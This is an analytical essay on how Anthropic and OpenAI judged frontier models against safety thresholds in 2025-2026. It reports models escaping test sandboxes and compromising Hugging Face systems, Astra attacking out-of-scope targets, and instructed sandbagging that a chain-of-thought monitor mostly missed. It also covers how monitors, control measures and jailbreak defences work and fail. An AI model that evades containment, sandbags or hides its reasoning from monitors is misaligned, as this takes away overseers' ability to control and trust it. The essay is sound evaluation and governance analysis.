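Chance alone can make a result inconclusive. Suppose that a company has decided that a model which reliably solves 80 percent of a certain kind of task has crossed a threshold. It tests the model on 20 tasks, and the model solves 17, or 85 percent. The company wants to know the model's true success rate, the share it would solve if there were an endless supply of such tasks. A standard way to calculate a 95 percent interval for that rate, the Wilson interval, is:

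[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate (0.85), n is the number of tasks (20) and z is 1.96, the value for 95 percent confidence. The result is (0.946 ± 0.184) ÷ 1.192, or roughly 64 to 95 percent. The 80 percent cut-off is well inside this range, so the test does not show whether the model is above it. At the same 85 percent score, the company would need about 250 tasks to get the whole interval above 80 percent.

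Real tests can be even smaller. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 4 of the 12 hard tasks in one of Google's cybersecurity benchmarks, and the same formula gives an interval of about 14 to 61 percent. Google had other evidence, including results on 28 medium tasks, but 12 hard tasks are too few to measure modest progress at the difficult end, where the threshold is likely to be.

Published confidence intervals may also be too narrow. OpenAI calculates its own by resampling the model's repeated attempts at each problem. It cautions that this method accounts for variation between attempts at the same problem but misses some of the variation that comes from the choice of problems. If a model solved all five problems in a test on every attempt, its interval would have zero width, even though it might have failed five other problems.

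### Saturation, contamination and weak elicitation

Adding tasks to a test does not help if they are too easy for the best models. A test is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. Opus 4.6 scored about 100 percent on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, when it had 30 attempts at each. Anthropic concluded that its existing cybersecurity benchmarks could no longer track progress, and its staff had seen signs of abilities that the benchmarks did not capture. A saturated test can no longer help rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, but a perfect score does not show that it has, because the threshold may require far more ability than the hardest question.

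Developers can write harder tests, but this makes results harder to compare over time. OpenAI rebuilt its set of hacking challenges before testing ChatGPT Agent, and models scored roughly 30 to 50 percent lower on the new set. The scores in its earlier system cards were no longer comparable, so OpenAI had to run two older models again.

A test is contaminated when its answers were in the model's training data. In an example Anthropic gives from a mathematics competition, Opus 4.5 reached the fraction 27,903/32,768 and only had to add the two numbers to get 60,671. Instead it wrote 237, which was the correct answer to the original problem but did not follow from its working. Anthropic had tried to filter such material out, for instance by dropping documents that shared more than 40 percent of their 20-token sequences with a test (a token is a word or part of a word), but reworded questions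 and answers got through. A model that can browse the web can also look up answers during the test.

Contamination makes a model look more capable than it is, while weak elicitation makes it look less capable. Elicitation means drawing out a model's full ability with good prompts, tools, repeated attempts and scaffolding (software that lets a model work through long tasks). In one automated test, Opus 4.6 more than doubled its score when Anthropic replaced its standard scaffold with an experimental one.

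The number of attempts matters as much. If a model solves a task on 20 percent of its tries, and each try is independent, the chance that it succeeds at least once in 12 tries is:

1 − 0.8¹² ≈ 0.93

The same model therefore scores 20 percent when testers allow one attempt and 93 percent when they allow 12. The relevant figure depends on the danger. An attacker who can tell when an exploit has worked can keep trying, but someone following a faulty laboratory protocol may lose weeks before noticing the error.

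Attackers may also spend longer on elicitation than the company did, so the company has to guess what they would achieve. Google DeepMind argues that this problem is smaller for AI research, because it does not expect anyone else to put significantly more effort into using its models for that research than it does itself. It can therefore use its own rate of progress as evidence, as Anthropic later did.

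A model might also recognize that it is being tested and behave differently. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic found that suppressing the model's recognition of tests modestly increased some kinds of misaligned behavior and had limited effects otherwise. That finding concerns how a model tends to behave, but a model could in principle also hide what it is able to do. OpenAI calls this deliberate underperformance sandbagging. If OpenAI found sandbagging, it would look for a test that overcomes it, or else assume a conservative upper bound on the model's real ability.

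These errors cannot be assumed to cancel out, because nobody knows how large each one is for a given model. Developers also have no settled outside standard to use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that the field lacks a stable scientific consensus and that most AI-specific risk-management standards were written for narrower systems. When a company describes its conclusion as a holistic judgment, outsiders have no agreed method for showing that it is wrong.

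### Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6

In November 2025, Anthropic's policy had a threshold, called AI R&D-4, for a model that could "fully automate the work of an entry-level ..." The company had set benchmark scores below which it could easily rule out a crossing. Opus 4.5 roughly reached those scores that month, so Anthropic could no longer easily rule out a crossing from the benchmarks alone.

Anthropic did not conclude that the model had crossed the threshold. The benchmarks consisted of short, well-defined tasks, whereas a junior researcher has to stay on course for weeks, investigate problems and work with colleagues. Anthropic therefore asked 18 employees who were among the heaviest users of the model for coding, and none believed it could fully automate a junior researcher's job. Its doubt about the benchmarks is reasonable, but it had chosen the benchmark scores in advance to avoid relying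 on impressions, and it still relied on its employees' impressions after the model reached those scores.

The same thing happened in February 2026, with less evidence. Opus 4.6 exceeded most of the thresholds for short tasks. None of the 16 employees surveyed thought it could replace an entry-level researcher with current or near-future tools, though some thought it could with sufficiently powerful ones. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"* concluded that Anthropic based its determination mainly on this survey because most of its autonomy tests were saturated.

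Sixteen opinions are weak evidence for ruling something out. Even if the 16 had been a random sample of the staff, up to 19 percent of all employees could disagree with them under the formula above. They also worked for the company whose product was awaiting release. thezvi agreed with releasing Opus 4.6 under ASL-3 but thought Anthropic's process was "breaking down" and not on track to reliably get the right answer for Opus 5.

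Anthropic had already partly solved this problem by doing what a crossing required, which let it comply with its policy without settling whether one had occurred. A crossing would have required it to have ASL-3 security, which it already had, and to make the case that it had reduced the risk from a model pursuing goals of its own to an acceptable level. When it released Opus 4.5, it promised to write a report making that case for every future frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had crossed. It wrote one for Opus 4.6 and put the risk of sabotage at "very low but not negligible."

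This is probably the best option for a developer that can no longer measure how close its model is to a threshold, though it depends on the duty being easy to meet. A company can write an extra report for a model that may not need one, but it is unlikely to halt development every time it is unsure.

The rewritten RSP puts less emphasis on ruling thresholds in or out and more on assessing overall risk, according to *Section 2*, an outside summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic still decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, sometimes by comparing it with another model. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, Anthropic found that the model had not crossed the automated-research threshold, partly because it was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had already assessed. The comparison saves work, but any mistake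 in the assessment of Fable 5 carries over to Opus 5.

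## OpenAI's Astra and the Critical cybersecurity threshold

Critical is the only level at which OpenAI's framework calls for a halt to development, and Astra is the first model that OpenAI has placed at that level. The company paused some work on Astra and its successors in the summer of 2026, but part of that pause followed a security incident involving other models, so it is harder to tell how much the threshold contributed.

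### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, some OpenAI models, not including Astra, broke out of the isolated environment where the company was testing their hacking skill. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and some systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models had been working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI explained in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

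OpenAI tested the models with weaker safeguards than its released products use, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. It later concluded that the released products' safeguards would have prevented the incident. This is reassuring about those products but less so about research, because measuring a dangerous ability means running the model with some of its protections off and relying more on isolation to contain it.

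After the incident, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way of running code, then reviewed each workload before letting it resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, on the latest models the company intended to release.

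### From the August warning to the release

On August 7, after several days of tests and expert assessments, OpenAI warned that Astra might be Critical. It then imposed stricter security requirements on internal work with the model, including isolated test environments, restricted network access and encryption of the model's weights. Work that did not yet meet these requirements had to stop. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI had voluntarily told the White House about the delay, and that OpenAI could be the first leading developer to commit to slowing one of its own models over cyber risk.

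By August 18, the two-week pause had ended, but OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold and many Astra workloads had not resumed. The company continued smaller training runs and tests. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping, and that the industry had settled on the milder word "pacing."

OpenAI restarted the large run for future versions of Astra on August 28. It designated Astra as Critical on September 1 and released it on September 3, 27 days after the first public warning. In the September 1 announcement, OpenAI attributed the two-week pause to the Hugging Face incident and the need to harden its training systems. The threshold finding is more likely the reason for the stricter controls on Astra, and for halting noncompliant work until it met them, than for the pause.

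### The evidence for the designation

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, even at the lowest reasoning effort tested. The benchmark is a set of 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model receives the vulnerable code, the patch and a short description, and has to build an attack. It gets partial credit for intermediate steps, and full credit if it runs code of its choice on the target in any of five attempts.

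The scoring method makes this less impressive than it sounds. Suppose that every attempt succeeds independently with the same probability p. The chance of full credit on all 41 flaws is then:

(1 − (1 − p)⁵)⁴¹

This comes to about one half when p is 0.56, so a model that failed 44 percent of the time could have an even chance of a perfect score. Astra may also have memorized some of the answers. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different published flaw it had memorized.

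OpenAI therefore built a second version from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra took control of the target much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used far fewer tokens. It also found and exploited two unreported flaws, which OpenAI began disclosing to the software's maintainers. This is better evidence because Astra could not have memorized attacks on flaws that were still unknown. On SRE-Bench, a test of reverse engineering built from private programs, Astra solved 99.2 percent of 262 challenges within four attempts, compared with 68.7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

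Most of these tests gave the model a known flaw or a small, self-contained program. The Critical threshold concerns unknown flaws in well-defended systems, so OpenAI's experts also ran longer trials on a widely used browser and an operating system kernel. They supervised for safety and checked the results, but could not give Astra ideas or steer its research. Astra had the source code, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 subagents, copies of itself that could work on parts of the problem in parallel.

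In the browser trial, Astra produced a working attack after 29 hours. The experts then found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the defenses in the public release. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the public release, which took another 12 hours. In the operating system trial, Astra took at most 12 hours to find several unknown flaws and use one to gain full control from an ordinary user account.

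The outside evidence was more mixed. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, gave Astra 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra's successes included finding previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges.

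OpenAI gave more weight to the successes than to Irregular's result, which a company looking for a reason to wait could have cited. This counts in OpenAI's favor, although it had already spent weeks preparing safeguards that would let it release a Critical model.

### Safeguards against misuse

On OpenAI's jailbreak tests for cybersecurity, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. The comparison may overstate Astra's resistance to jailbreaks, since OpenAI notes in the system card that its fixed jailbreak prompts were designed to defeat earlier models. OpenAI had a separate attacking model, not used in Astra's training, write half of those prompts.

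Attackers can also try more than once. If each of ten attempts had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, at least one would succeed 59 percent of the time (1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59). Real attempts are not independent, and refusal is only one of several protections. Classifiers also monitor the conversation and, in some cases, the model's internal activity, and can block an answer when the model does not refuse. In its own searches, OpenAI found new jailbreaks that produced help with building attacks, and it added protections against them. Four outside companies found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria for severity.

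Restricting access probably reduces the risk of misuse as much as any of the other safeguards. OpenAI first opened Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers, and planned to give more defenders access later through a program called Daybreak Blue. Defenders use proof-of-concept attacks to check whether a flaw is dangerous. Astra completed 2.4 percent of requests to create them with ordinary access, and 92 percent with Daybreak Blue. The safety of the release therefore depends heavily on how well OpenAI vets the people it lets in and whether their accounts stay secure.

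### Safeguards against the model itself

The Hugging Face incident had involved no malicious user, so OpenAI also needed protection against a model that attacked something on its own initiative. From August 7, it monitored all internal use of Astra that involved tools. Automated systems examined the model's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working. OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring required additional computing power equal to about 20 percent of what the monitored models used.

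OpenAI aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, staff were expected to pause the work unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. A model could therefore keep working for up to about an hour after the first flag. OpenAI added similar monitoring for customers but warned that harmful actions could still occur before the system stopped them.

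OpenAI also tested whether Astra would misbehave when given the chance. One evaluation paired very hard ExploitGym tasks with an easier but forbidden target. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went after the forbidden target in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised the system card to stress that finding no failures in such tests does not establish that a model is reliable elsewhere.

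The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had already found some failures when it gave Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulation where the internet appeared to be available by accident. Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they explicitly ruled it out. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and the institute could not tell how much this affected its behavior. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found little misbehavior, but Astra mentioned in up to half of the samples that it might be under evaluation. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence either way.

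### Harder to monitor than its predecessor

Monitoring works best when a model's written reasoning shows what the model is doing. OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning shows less than GPT-5.6 Sol's, mainly because it is shorter and more often leaves out revealing details.

Astra also has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol. In one set of tests, OpenAI asked models to follow an arbitrary rule in their reasoning, such as alternating between capital and lowercase letters. In passages of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the rule 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that can shape its reasoning this precisely might also be able to keep evidence of misbehavior out of it.

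Models no longer need written reasoning for some tasks. The AI Security Institute tested models on mathematics problems that they had to answer immediately, and graded the problems' difficulty in minutes. Astra solved half of the problems at a difficulty of about 31 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute cautioned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training.

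The most worrying result concerned sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. OpenAI told the models to sandbag on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide it. A monitor reading only the chain of thought caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate errors but less than 11 percent of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if it sandbagged in secret.

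This casts little doubt on the cybersecurity designation, since Astra had already reached the highest level. It matters more for the two areas where OpenAI rated Astra lower, biology (High) and AI self-improvement (below High). OpenAI gave the self-improvement rating partly because Astra scored below the cut-off on tests such as finding bugs in the company's research experiments. OpenAI reported no cases of Astra sandbagging on these tests without being told to, but its monitors provide only weak evidence that there were none.

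However, OpenAI got most of these results by instructing Astra to evade detection. When the model tried to sabotage a realistic copy of OpenAI's systems, a sensitive monitor with access to both its actions and its reasoning caught almost every successful attempt. Astra also seemed unable to hide complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text. OpenAI argued that its main protection was Astra's good behavior, with monitoring as a second layer.

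But some of the evidence for that good behavior came from reading the chain of thought. OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks and counted 34 serious flags for Astra, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may well have behaved better, but some of the drop could reflect reasoning that revealed less. OpenAI has promised that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit," but it has not named the limit.

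### The conduct compared with the April 2025 framework

The table compares the main provisions of the framework then in force with what OpenAI did up to Astra's release.

| Provision | What OpenAI did | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Start work on safeguards once a model seems likely to cross | Strengthened them before the designation | Met |
| Add safeguards during development if a model has reached Critical or is forecast to | Tightened isolation, encryption and monitoring from August 7 | Met from that date |
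| Halt development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard | Paused work that fell short of its new requirements and continued the rest | Open to dispute |
| Sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm before release | Approved the safeguards after an internal review | Met in OpenAI's judgment |
| Work with outside testers when available and feasible | Used several, some for only a few days | Met |
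| Publish test results, safeguards and reasons for release | Published a system card on release day | Met |
| Update the framework before any model reaches Critical (an expectation) | Announced a revision but had not made it | Not fulfilled |

The halt provision is the most important and the hardest to apply. OpenAI used the phrase "halt further development," but it never stopped all development of Astra. It paused certain training for two weeks, held back the large run for longer, and continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls.

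Whether this was enough depends on when the duty began and when it ended. If it began with the designation on September 1, OpenAI had already put its new requirements in place and had nothing left to halt. If it began when Astra acquired the capability, it could have begun before August 7, when OpenAI was training the model without all of the later protections. OpenAI could hardly have followed the rule at that point, because it had not yet identified Astra as possibly Critical.

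The duty to halt ends when OpenAI has "specified" the right safeguards, so a written standard would be enough to lift it. Another provision limits this loophole by requiring safeguards to sufficiently minimize the risk during development. OpenAI had a list of stricter controls on August 7 and stopped the Astra work that did not meet them. On a reasonable reading, it had specified a standard by then and could continue any work that complied.

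Nobody outside OpenAI can compare that list with a standard for the Critical level, because the framework does not contain one. Its appendix of example safeguards covers only the High level, and includes isolated workloads, restricted internet access, encryption and AI monitors. The August measures were stricter versions of these safeguards. OpenAI may have made them strict enough, but it decided how strict they had to be while it was building them. It had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, and an update could have set the standard in advance.

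### Compliance as judged by the company

There is a good case that OpenAI kept its promise. It acted on a suspicion instead of waiting for proof, and it accepted what it called great cost and delays to its research. It designated Astra as Critical even though the evidence was debatable. It also published results that made its product look worse, including the decline in monitoring, when it could have appeared to comply while disclosing much less.

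The main objection is that OpenAI made the judgments itself. It wrote the threshold, ran the browser and operating system trials, set the standard for its safeguards, decided that they met it and then released the model. The system card only summarizes the internal report on safeguards, partly because the details could help attackers. Outside testers contributed evidence but could not delay the release, and some had little time. Apollo Research had three days, and the AI Security Institute could not complete its tests of how easily Astra might evade monitors while acting as an agent. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* said in August that the process had no referee and that the test would be whether it held up under commercial pressure.

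OpenAI probably complied with the text. This finding is weaker than it sounds because the text lets OpenAI decide when a halt can end and when the remaining risk is acceptable. The company would have clearly breached it only by ignoring its own test results or by releasing Astra after its own reviewers found the safeguards inadequate, and there is no public evidence that it did either.

### The September containment failure

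On September 20, less than three weeks after Astra's release, a research model in training got past OpenAI's network isolation and gained limited internet access. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

The failure undermines OpenAI's earlier confidence in its training environment. In August, the company described new network controls designed so that a single compromised workload or service would not be enough to reach the internet. It restarted its large training run on August 28 on the basis that its new safety and security requirements were in place, but a model reached the internet 23 days later.

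This was not necessarily a breach. The framework's standard concerns the risk of severe harm, and limited internet access is far less serious. The strictest duties during development would also apply only if the model was at or near Critical. The framework requires OpenAI to review its safeguards when it finds evidence that they are not working, and an 11-day halt went further than a review. But if the model did have Critical capability, it would be hard to argue that its safeguards had been sufficient.

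OpenAI's two broadest pauses in training each followed a model's escape from containment, while the August test results led to narrower restrictions on one family of models. The escapes slowed training more than the threshold did, even though a threshold is supposed to make a developer act before something goes wrong.

OpenAI changed its procedures over the following two months. On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's aspiration was for this documentation to amount to a safety case, a full argument from evidence of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. On October 23, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described moving training into offline environments and using the company's strongest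 models to attack the new barriers. The models found further weaknesses, including in hardened virtual machines.

OpenAI brought these measures together on November 18 in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which covers research, internal use and public release. Models in training no longer have live internet access, and work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached it, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Staff can also cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order. That is a large improvement on stopping each job separately, but the 35 seconds begin only after somebody has noticed a problem and decided to act.

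OpenAI loosens the protections once its own staff start using a model. IT之家 reports that employees may then give it access to more of the internet, the company's messages and its code, so OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment and on real-time monitoring. The November document comes closer to a published Critical standard than anything in the April 2025 framework, but it appeared 11 weeks after the designation.

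On November 30, OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage caused by the September pause as a reason for common industry standards, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). In OpenAI's post, *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. They wanted the first shared threshold to depend on whether developers can reliably monitor their models, an area in which Astra had done worse than its predecessor.

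## Anthropic and the threshold for AI-accelerated research

Before Anthropic declared its automated-research threshold met on November 10, 2026, it had to work out how fast the whole company was improving its models and how much of that speed came from AI. This was harder to measure than whether Astra could break into a browser, which OpenAI could test. Anthropic published several estimates during the year. METR reviewed two of its Risk Reports and found faults in both.

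### The February Risk Report

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. It relied heavily on its survey of 16 employees.

METR agreed with the conclusion but did not think Anthropic had supported it. The survey was small, its answer options were coarse, and METR had found in earlier research that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the report alone. It agreed because of evidence that had emerged since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of any public report of the model automating a major field.

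In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which took account of Anthropic's planned corrections, METR dropped its complaint about the miscount. More importantly, it still objected that Anthropic had asked whether AI could fully automate research and had overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research long before then. METR also asked for more leading indicators, measures that would show a change early.

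Later accounts from Anthropic's staff supported the objection. By the fall, they were telling METR that AI was speeding up their research mainly as an assistant, with people still in charge.

### Ways of measuring research speed

The easiest way to estimate how much AI speeds up research is to ask the researchers. In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. That was double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and one person's gain does not carry over to the whole company.

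Counting output is more objective, but it can overstate productivity. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers were each producing eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026, but warned that this almost certainly overstated their productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, applied standard economic models to the same figure and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output, provided that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree.

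A controlled trial, in which developers do some tasks with AI and others without, should show how much AI helps, provided developers don't hold back the tasks where it helps most. In a trial run by METR (2026), developers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. Leaving out such tasks makes a trial underestimate how much AI helps.

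Anthropic's policy concerns how fast models improve, which even a perfect measure of productivity would not show. Anthropic and METR therefore rely on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. If the score rises twice as fast as before, the models are improving twice as fast, at least on the kinds of tasks in the index.

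The drawback is that the index reveals a change late. Researchers have to find an improvement, train a model that uses it and test that model before the score moves, and the change then has to stand out from the ordinary variation between models. Suppose that an index has been rising by 10 points a year and the pace suddenly doubles to 20. After three months, the score is only 2.5 points above the old trend:

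(20 − 10) × 0.25 = 2.5

If models usually land within 3 points of the trend, nobody could at first tell the change apart from one unusually good model. The change only starts to become clear after six months, when the gap reaches 5 points.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, described in Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, is an indicator that moves sooner. Anthropic uses it to grade AI's role in different kinds of research work, from no involvement to full autonomy. Claude "leads" a piece of work if it can complete most of it from a high-level prompt with human oversight. Claude led less than 1 percent of the measured work in February and 26 percent in August.

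A rise that steep is a clear warning, but it is hard to tell from it how much faster research is going. If these shares correspond to time, Claude did its 26 percent instantly, and everything else took as long as before, research would go only about a third faster (1 ÷ 0.74 ≈ 1.35). The real effect is probably larger, since AI also helps with most of the remaining work, but the index does not measure how much larger.

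### The August report and the factor of 1.97

Anthropic's next Risk Report came out in mid-August. By then, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into the company's production systems, Benzinga (2026) reported. Anthropic judged that AI had made its research significantly faster but did not believe the pace had doubled. It was less confident in this assessment than before because its most concrete tests were saturating.

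The public version of the report put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2." Anthropic was fairly confident that causes other than AI had produced the speedup it saw in 2025, though it thought AI had become a key factor in sustaining the faster trend. Zinner recounts that METR, which had access to the unredacted version, used its figures to calculate an acceleration of a factor of 1.97.

Both statements are accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2. But a reader of the public version could reasonably have guessed 1.3 or 1.5, and would not have known that the company was within 2 percent of a doubling. *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, an Associated Press story published by NDTV, reports METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring." The RSP allows Anthropic to redact sensitive details, so this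 was not clearly a breach, but it fits poorly with the policy's stated intention that Risk Reports be "direct, candid, and informative."

METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July 15, but most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking that it had not. The difference is understandable because the error in any such estimate is far larger than the 0.03 between 1.97 and 2, and the policy also requires AI to be a substantial cause of the doubling. If other causes had started the acceleration in 2025, a reviewer could accept the figure and still doubt that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

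Anthropic's chief executive soon described the change in stronger terms. On September 12, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer. He gave this as one of his reasons for wanting the industry to slow down.

### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR was already conducting a larger study, which it published on November 5 as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR's staff worked on the study from August 12 to October 29. METR takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it free access to their models.

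thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's summary of the data it saw. It included benchmark scores for unreleased models, computing power used in training, gains in the efficiency of algorithms, headcount, coding activity, spending on AI agents, and forecasts for a future model. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff. Anthropic withheld a few items as too sensitive.

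METR found that the AECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After considering its other evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

Anthropic's own recent figures had been lower. Its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speedup of at least 1.5, and the card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. METR's benchmark figure was higher than the Haiku figure because it included unreleased models. Three of these had finished training between July and October, and each was more capable than any model available to the public, so Anthropic's releases alone understated how fast it was progressing.

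METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80 percent of it by October, though it stressed how uncertain this was. Part of the argument is that the index began to climb faster at about the time Claude became able to write code by itself for hours, as Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* METR thought that other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025. New data, hiring or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but they do not easily explain why it lasted a year.

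Readers cannot check most of this reasoning. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its conclusions about risk and disclose that they depended on redacted material. It acknowledged that the public must therefore trust its judgment far more than is ideal.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and the official responsible for the RSP, defended the redactions, arguing that an exact account of what was driving the speedup would be commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster. This is a serious reason, since a report that warned of acceleration while spreading it would defeat its own purpose. But it also means that Anthropic will feel able to publish less of the evidence as it better understands why its research is speeding up.

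METR's researchers also disagreed considerably among themselves about how to interpret the evidence, though most of those on the project came to believe in a rough doubling, according to the study's text as reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. They looked for bottlenecks that might slow progress over the next 12 months and found no significant ones, but they had changed their minds about this several times as more information arrived and were not confident in the answer.

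### How much depends on the baseline

The philosopher Toby Ord offers the best-known alternative reading of the benchmark scores. He points out that Anthropic's Mythos models came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-time jump in ability. If that jump explains part of the faster rise in scores, progress since October 2025 has been only about 1.4 times as fast as before. This figure is below METR's confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 but doesn't contradict it, because the interval covers random error in fitting the trend, not the choice of trend.

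METR repeated its analysis with other statistical methods, with different benchmarks and with some models left out, and nearly always got an answer close to two. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, adds that the scores were just the part of METR's reasoning that Anthropic had not redacted, and were never the main reason for its conclusion. That may be right, but the public evidence still doesn't answer Ord's objection.

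The index favors tasks that are easy to grade, so it may exaggerate progress on messier work. It has also missed some real gains, since AI's scores in mathematics have not risen much faster even as AI has begun to solve famous problems. Anthropic's acceleration looks smaller when its models are compared with rivals' models instead of its own earlier ones. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, or that rivals may have tuned their models more closely to the tests.

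The baseline matters even more for the threshold, because METR and the RSP use different ones. METR compared Anthropic's current pace with its pace from March 2024 to October 2025. The RSP requires a doubling of the fastest extended progress that Anthropic has seen without significant help from AI. METR warned that early growth may have been unusually slow. If Anthropic's fastest stretch without AI was 20 percent quicker than METR's baseline, the acceleration shrinks:

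1.9 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 1.6

The correction could instead raise the acceleration above 1.9. AI may already have been helping noticeably by 2025, and a baseline without that help would be lower.

The RSP also requires a doubling of the pace that Anthropic would expect without AI, so the share owed to AI matters too. Set the old pace at 1 and the new one at 1.9, and assume that the different causes simply add up. If AI explains 80 percent of the extra 0.9, it contributes 0.72. Other causes would have raised the pace to 1.18 by themselves, and 1.9 is only about 1.6 times that. For the pace to be double what it would have been without AI, the overall acceleration would have to be about 2.7:

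2.7 ÷ (1 + 0.2 × 1.7) ≈ 2

On this strict reading, Anthropic had probably not crossed the threshold by October, although 2.7 is within METR's range of uncertainty. A looser reading requires only a rough doubling caused mainly by AI, which fits Cotra's view that the company had already crossed the threshold. The public evidence does not settle which is right. Anthropic could therefore have left the question open, but a few days later it chose the more cautious answer and declared the threshold met.

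### The prospectus and the Mythos 5.2 system card

Anthropic made the declaration in the prospectus for its stock-market listing and revised the relevant passage twice in 15 days. In the first version, dated October 26, it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On November 2 it added that this had already happened and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*, which summarizes a TechCrunch story, explains that the warning concerned future models. Anthropic still said it had not designated any of its current models as meeting the threshold.

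On November 10 Anthropic deleted that statement and wrote that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold." It attributed this to its overall rate of progress and to what it expected from future models. It said it was still assessing the data and "evaluating the implications." Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page, so people who did not read share filings could easily have missed the change.

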